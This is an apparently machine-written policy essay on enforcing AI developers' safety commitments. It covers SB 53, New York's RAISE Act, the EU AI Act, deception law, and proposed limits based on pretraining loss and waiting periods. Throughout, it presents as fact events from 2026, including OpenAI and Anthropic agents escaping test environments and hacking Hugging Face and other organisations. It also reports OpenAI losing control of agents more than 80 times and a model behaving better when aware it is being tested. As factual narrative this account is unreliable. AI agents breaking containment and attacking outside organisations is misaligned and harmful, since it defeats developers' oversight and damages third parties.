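The penalties are small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the law passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law provides no other sanction for breaking a framework, so it gives the attorney general no power to block a release.

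Detection is a bigger weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public cannot see them. Most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer's AI agents could hack another company without triggering a report. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face.

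### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company's framework required special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

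OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. But OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

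The Midas Project's best argument was that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model, when it had an obvious interest in how the rule was read. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove a violation. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong, or that the model had an ability nobody can measure definitively. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and there seems to have been no public ruling or penalty since.

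The group's second complaint, in September, was simpler. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The framework OpenAI published in May to comply with the law requires it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

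OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project noted that this framework doesn't cover loss of control. This complaint is stronger than the first because anyone can check whether OpenAI published the tiers, and SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their framework assessments. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned tiers without publishing them, or that its other ratings serve the same purpose. If it lost on all three releases, and the court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

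### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act will apply similar rules from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk explains that large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

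The most important difference between New York's law and California's is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. If those powers cover the content of frameworks, the office could require developers to say exactly what would put a model over a threshold, which would prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

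The federal government may weaken both laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

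### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Signatories usually have to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code is therefore close to a capability-threshold policy backed by a regulator. Its four main risks are the same four that appear in OpenAI's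 May framework.

The European Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

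The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against leading developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Anthropic's agents had hacked three. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks hit any organisation based in the EU. Officially, it was still assessing their replies.

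Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The scope of the exemption matters for recursive self-improvement, because if it covers agents that escape from a test, it may also cover agents that a company uses only to develop its next model.

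A pledge not to build certain systems has no separate legal force under the EU AI Act, but investigators could use it as evidence. If Microsoft told the Commission that it manages loss of control by not building highly autonomous systems, the Commission could ask for its research plans to check whether this was true.

### Suing over false statements

Laws against deception can reach both forms of red line because they apply to public statements, whether or not those statements appear in a framework. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that mislead consumers. The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors can act when a company misleads people who buy or sell its shares.

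To win, plaintiffs generally need to show that the company said something false or misleading that mattered to its audience. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague optimism, because a reasonable person wouldn't rely on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company's code of ethics had misled them because the chief executive had broken it. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational". Microsoft AI could argue that its code of conduct is aspirational too.

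Promises about the future are also hard to sue over. A company that changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied, so whoever sues usually needs evidence that when the company made the promise, it didn't mean to keep it or knew that it couldn't. A specific claim about the present or past is easier to test against records.

Suleyman's best-known refusal would be hard for an investor to enforce. *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI* (Roth, 2025) quotes him as writing that Microsoft's superintelligence wouldn't be "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" but would be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". He was describing a system that did not yet exist, and every system has some limits. An investor would have to prove what "high" meant and that Microsoft was planning something different when he wrote that. A leaked research plan might be enough,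 but an autonomous product released two years later probably wouldn't.

OpenAI's threshold promise is to slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard, as we have done before" and as its framework requires. The promise itself is almost as hard to sue on as Suleyman's, since OpenAI decides what is sufficient. But "as we have done before" is a claim about the past, and it would be false if OpenAI had never slowed or stopped work for this reason. It appears to be true, because the company paused some internal work on Astra in August. The reference to the framework is just as easy to check. These factual claims make OpenAI's statement easier to sue on than Suleyman's. A pledge never to build a system could also include a factual claim, such as "No Microsoft AI system has ever started a training run without a person's approval."

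California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on this kind of factual claim. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. In August, a letter from several states, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), had similarly said that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was in fact "secure and isolated".

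Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he wants a court to order the company to stop such risky work, Barmann reported. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls, though it may be a fair complaint about who gets sued.

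The complaint's caption cites the two older laws but not SB 53, which was written for AI developers. Under the older laws, a court can order changes as well as impose penalties, and the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework. In June, Florida filed a similar suit accusing OpenAI of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

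An investigation can also uncover evidence that outsiders can't get. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Since most evidence that a company broke a pledge never to build a system is internal, this power may matter more for such pledges than the size of any fine.

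Securities law can be stricter about statements in share offering documents. If one is false and material, investors who bought the shares can often recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's declaration in its November filing that it had met its threshold for AI research therefore carries more legal risk than the same words on a website. But investors can sue only if they lost money, and crossing a red line might raise the share price.

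### Boards, employees, customers and ratings

Without a law, a board is best placed to stop a project. It can enforce either kind of red line, but shareholders and executives strongly influence who sits on it. OpenAI's board also answers to regulators, because a charitable foundation oversees the company. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). The following month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The two states' power over OpenAI doesn't depend on how the company words its thresholds, but they have no comparable power over Microsoft.

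Employees are the most likely to notice that a company has broken a pledge never to build a certain system. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, except for any report that accuses a director.

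These protections work better for thresholds than for refusals. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who found that another team was building a self-improving system might not qualify. Breaking a pledge made in an essay also doesn't in itself violate SB 53, so even a protected employee might have to show that the project was dangerous. Microsoft's internal channels are broader. Any employee can anonymously report concerns about its framework or about "AI governance at Microsoft more broadly", which seems to include a broken refusal, but the report goes to Microsoft itself.

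A customer or business partner can write a red line into a contract, as OpenAI did when it capped Microsoft's computing power. A bank or a government could, for example, ask its supplier to guarantee that no AI system can change its own weights without a person's approval. Only buyers with a lot of bargaining power are likely to get such a term.

Outside ratings help customers and investors compare companies, but they impose no penalty, and low grades have not obviously hurt sales. SaferAI, a non-profit group, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in late 2025 and gave them between 8% and 35%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, graded eight companies in December 2025 and gave none higher than a C+. SaferAI's method suits thresholds because it scores what a framework contains. Under that method, a company gets no credit for saying in an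 interview that it refuses to build a certain system.

### Is an absolute prohibition easier to enforce?

Supporters of absolute prohibitions argue that such commitments leave a company less to dispute. The GPT-5.3-Codex case partly supports this argument. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to establish that the model was High for cybersecurity risk, that the safeguards were required even without long-range autonomy, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. If OpenAI had instead promised never to release a model rated High, only the rating, which OpenAI had announced, would matter.

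A prohibition with a single condition would be easy to enforce if it used a level defined in a published framework. "We will not build an unbounded system" also has a single condition, but nobody could say with confidence what would breach it.

| Means of enforcement | Threshold in a published framework | Refusal in an essay or interview | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | the company must comply with it | only if the statement is false or misleading | $1 million per violation |
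| RAISE Act, from 2027 | the company must comply with it | no duty to comply | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | yes, through risk tiers | only as evidence | 3% of sales, or withdrawal of the model |
| Deception law | if the company misstates facts | if the company misstates facts | penalties, damages or a court order |
| Contract | if the contract includes it | if the contract includes it | damages or loss of the customer |

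Governments can enforce absolute prohibitions that they write into law. The EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including some forms of social scoring, and allows fines of up to 7% of annual sales for violations, more than twice the maximum for a general-purpose model. One ban covers manipulative techniques that have either the aim or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour and harming them, so a company can't escape it just by denying intent. None of the bans covers AI that improves itself, copies itself or acts with high autonomy, so a regulator who wanted to enforce a company's pledge not to build such systems could rely only on the company's own statements.

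SB 53 also gives companies a reason to leave pledges never to build certain systems out of their frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking a pledge in its framework but mostly can't be for breaking one it published in an essay. The law also discourages precise thresholds, since vague ones are harder to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are".

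Under current law, thresholds are easier to enforce than refusals, mainly because of where companies publish them. Microsoft could make its own refusals easier to enforce by adding one precise sentence to its framework, such as a rule that a named employee must approve every training run. California's attorney general could then subpoena the access records, and a single unapproved run would prove a violation.

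## Commitments that combine a prohibition with a measured limit

A developer can also forbid an outcome and name a measurement that shows when the outcome is near. Between 22 November and 4 December 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic published three proposals of this kind. They disagree about what to measure, and the disagreement is partly about which stage of training is more dangerous.

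### Loss, with an example

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in this stage is the most worth tracking because most AI methods build on the intelligence it produces.

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

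Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 12.5%. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.21. A better model gives the same tokens 50%, 50%, 50% and 25%, for a loss of 0.87. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 3.4 for the weaker model and 2.4 for the better one. A perplexity of 3.4 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

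OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model about 48%. These models differ enormously in what they can do, even though that gain looks modest for four years of work.

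### No further until people can monitor the models

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). A developer would have to wait for progress in a whole field of research, whereas an ordinary threshold policy lets it continue once its own safeguards are good enough.

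According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki favours using loss because one number reflects a wide range of abilities and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers might also use loss to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for yet. They can measure it before reinforcement learning (RL), the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Measuring it that early would avoid one weakness of thresholds, that developers often learn of a dangerous ability only after training it into the model.

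Developers would also reach the limit quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If developers set the limit at a loss of 0.70, a company whose best model was at 0.732 would reach it in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the sudden change, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small.

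Pachocki names four difficulties himself:

- Different laboratories' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that tell a developer what to do.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Comparing losses between companies is the easiest problem to solve. Companies split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens mean fewer but harder guesses, which raises the loss per token. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Connecting loss to evaluations is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so even a precise limit, such as 0.70, would not correspond to a known danger.

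OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field will agree to common limits. But Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a developer had crossed a limit or whether the milestone had been reached. The milestone may matter more than the number. If the milestone is easy to reach, the limit will be only a short delay. If nobody can say what would satisfy it, the limit will be permanent or, more likely, abandoned.

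### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing loss figures for his company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

#### Loss misses later training

Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the largest recent gains. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on the benchmark index AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

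| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so OpenAI's losses are not comparable with Anthropic's. Within each company, models with nearly the same loss differ widely in ability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

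This is Kaplan's best argument, because it relies on OpenAI's own models and does not depend on assumptions about anyone's motives. Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view four days earlier in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He noted that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that the measure misses "at least half the picture".

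The prohibition matters most for self-improvement. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably then build smarter ones despite the limit on loss. If they are right, every developer could obey the limit and still bring about what the limit was meant to prevent.

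#### Developers can manipulate it

A developer could make a model's pretraining loss look worse without making the finished model less useful, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining or by training towards a different objective. Customers never see pretraining loss, so this would hurt the company almost not at all. Lowering a capability score hurts the company more, because it has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

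Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test data would make its loss infinite. By that measure, it would be the worst model ever trained.

An auditor would spot that trick at once. Subtler tricks are harder to judge because a company might have good technical reasons to change its tokens or its training objective. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to reveal abilities the company had hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and improve the rule over time.

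#### A limit on pretraining may push work elsewhere

If developers cannot improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan also published misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated tests of four models that went through later training together.

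| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but there were only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may partly explain why it behaved well.

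Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people and monitoring systems to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Nobody has shown which danger is greater, and the answer may depend on how carelessly a company would run RL if it had nothing else to improve.

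Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Kaplan's points, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an *overhang*, a stock of unused discoveries. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump, and the discoveries could also spread through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay is worth having even if some of it is lost later. They would much prefer a version that also slowed the search for better algorithms.

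### What Kaplan would measure instead

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric". Kaplan has now proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results on models that outsiders cannot use.

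Using two measures would close the gap that Kaplan found. Suppose a rule had forbidden any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145. The loss limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and the score limit would have ruled out o3, while GPT-4o and o1 would have been allowed. However, the rule would have forbidden GPT-4.5 even though it was less capable than o1.

The added measures also have weaknesses. A developer cannot get a final capability score until the model exists. The speed of research is the measure closest to the outcome Kaplan wants to avoid, "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but METR's work at Anthropic showed that estimates of it are highly uncertain. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring seem the most useful addition because they bear directly on Pachocki's milestone. The tests could define that milestone if a developer promised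 not to train a stronger model until the developer's monitors caught a stated share of the current model's attempts at evasion.

Training compute would be a worse basis for a limit than loss or capability scores. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law applies. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future while using less compute than that.

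### Amodei's speed limit

In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. He defines the speed limits by the outcome they are meant to forbid.

The most concrete part is a waiting period. As Faisal describes it, a laboratory that had trained a model more advanced than the current frontier would not use it for AI research until a set number of days had passed. Anthropic is voluntarily introducing a 14-day wait, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The limit is measured in days, so nobody has to estimate how capable the model is or how much it speeds up research.

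To calculate the effect of the wait, we can assume that each model builds the next one and has to wait 14 days before starting.

| Days needed to build the next model | Generations a year with no wait | Generations a year with a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 28 | 13 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 52 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 365 | 24.3 |

The rule would allow no more than 26 generations of AI models a year, however fast AI became. A company can accept it now without giving up much, because models take months to build. It would slow development most in the case people fear, where AI produces new generations in days.

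But 26 generations a year could still be far too many, and the wait does not limit how much each one improves. After 14 days, the company could let the model do all of its research. A waiting period also ends on schedule whatever the safety tests find, so the developer would need to promise separately to act on bad results. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a new model. Depending on the definition, a laboratory that improved one model a little every day might never have to wait, or might never be allowed to use the model.

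Embedded evaluators would do the checking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by mid-October the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. An evaluator with access to the activity logs could check a 14-day wait fairly easily by comparing the date a model finished training with the date it first worked on research.

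Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This resembles Pachocki's form, because Anthropic is holding back training until its safety work catches up. Giving up time in that race is better evidence of willingness to wait than a promise. Outsiders can check the dates more easily than whether Anthropic has reached the higher standard.

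Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei's plan relies on a premise he asserts but doesn't defend, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptably small. If that premise is wrong, slowing the loop would mostly delay the harm.

Mowshowitz also criticises Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company that behaves well will draw its rivals into doing the same. He thinks it also draws them into racing towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practice is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. This weakens the case for staying in front, though Amodei would answer that the strategy works better for the leader. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum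 that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect companies from liability.

### Disclosure, and a ban with an end

In September 2026, Suleyman called for laboratories to disclose capabilities to third parties. He attached no limit to the call, but disclosure would let those parties check which company was closest to a shared limit. Herrera reported that Suleyman said labs had discussed embedded evaluators for years, and that he would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact. He also noted that there was no starting date and that details with regulators were unsettled, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR a month later shows that a company can begin without waiting for regulators.

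Competition law is another obstacle. AI executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaking American antitrust rules. Pachocki's version may therefore be more practical because, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory could adopt the common limits on its own.

Campaigners have called for a much stricter conditional prohibition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

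The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to build. A company could not end the ban by approving its own safeguards or by pointing to a careless rival. The signatories also deliberately required public support, a condition no laboratory test could satisfy, because they think the decision belongs to more people than AI researchers.

However, the statement sets no measurable threshold for where the prohibition begins or when it can be lifted. Nobody has agreed what share of scientists makes a consensus, and a developer could not tell from the text how close to superintelligence it may go. Pachocki's limit would fill the second gap because it forbids the next step as well as the final one. The statement gives some idea of whose agreement is needed before work resumes, which Pachocki leaves out.

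### Rewriting one sentence

The following hypothetical example starts with a simple refusal, "We will not build self-improving AI", and adds five things to it, one at a time.

A company's pledge could define self-improving AI as any AI system, or group of systems, that starts a training run or changes a model's weights without a named employee's approval. An investigator could then find a breach in the access records, and the company could not evade the pledge by combining permitted parts or using a model it bought. But the employee could approve hundreds of runs a day without reviewing them, which would leave AI directing the research.

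Each month the company measures the share of its research computing power that goes to experiments chosen by AI, with a limit of 50%. This catches a gradual loss of control that the definition would miss. The 50% figure is arbitrary, though, and the word "chosen" is a new weak point. If an AI system proposes ten experiments and an employee picks one, the company can record the choice as human.

If the measurement exceeds 50%, the company starts no new experiments chosen by AI until employees can again follow and direct the research. Staff can plan for this because they know in advance what they would have to stop. But the rule lets running experiments continue, so a company at 49% could start a six-month run just before the next measurement. The rule also gives the company a strong motive to find that it is still below 50%.

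A commitment can let an independent evaluator with access to the company's records decide whether the company has passed the limit and when it may resume, so that the people who want to continue don't make that decision. The company can still choose a sympathetic evaluator, replace a difficult one, or withhold records. A fixed term and a duty to publish any refusal of access would help, but the evaluator would still see only the records it knew to ask for.

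The company may tighten the rule at any time, but a looser version takes effect only 180 days after the company publishes it with the evaluator's opinion. This would have prevented a change like the one Anthropic made to its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A company that expected trouble could still announce a looser rule long before it needed one, when few people were paying attention.

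With all five additions, the commitment reads:

> We will not build or use self-improving AI, meaning any AI system or group of systems that starts a training run or changes a model's weights without a named employee's approval. Each month we will measure the share of our research computing power used for experiments chosen by AI. If it exceeds 50%, we will start no more of these experiments until employees can again follow and direct the research. An independent evaluator with access to our records will decide whether we have passed the limit and when we may resume. We may tighten this rule at any time. We may loosen it no sooner than 180 days after publishing the new text and the evaluator's opinion of it.

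The 180-day delay could also do harm. If researchers found in the second month that the indicator missed most of what AI was doing, the company could add a stricter one at once, but it would have to wait to replace the indicator with a better one that was looser in some respects. An exception for "technical corrections" would let the company weaken the rule without the delay.
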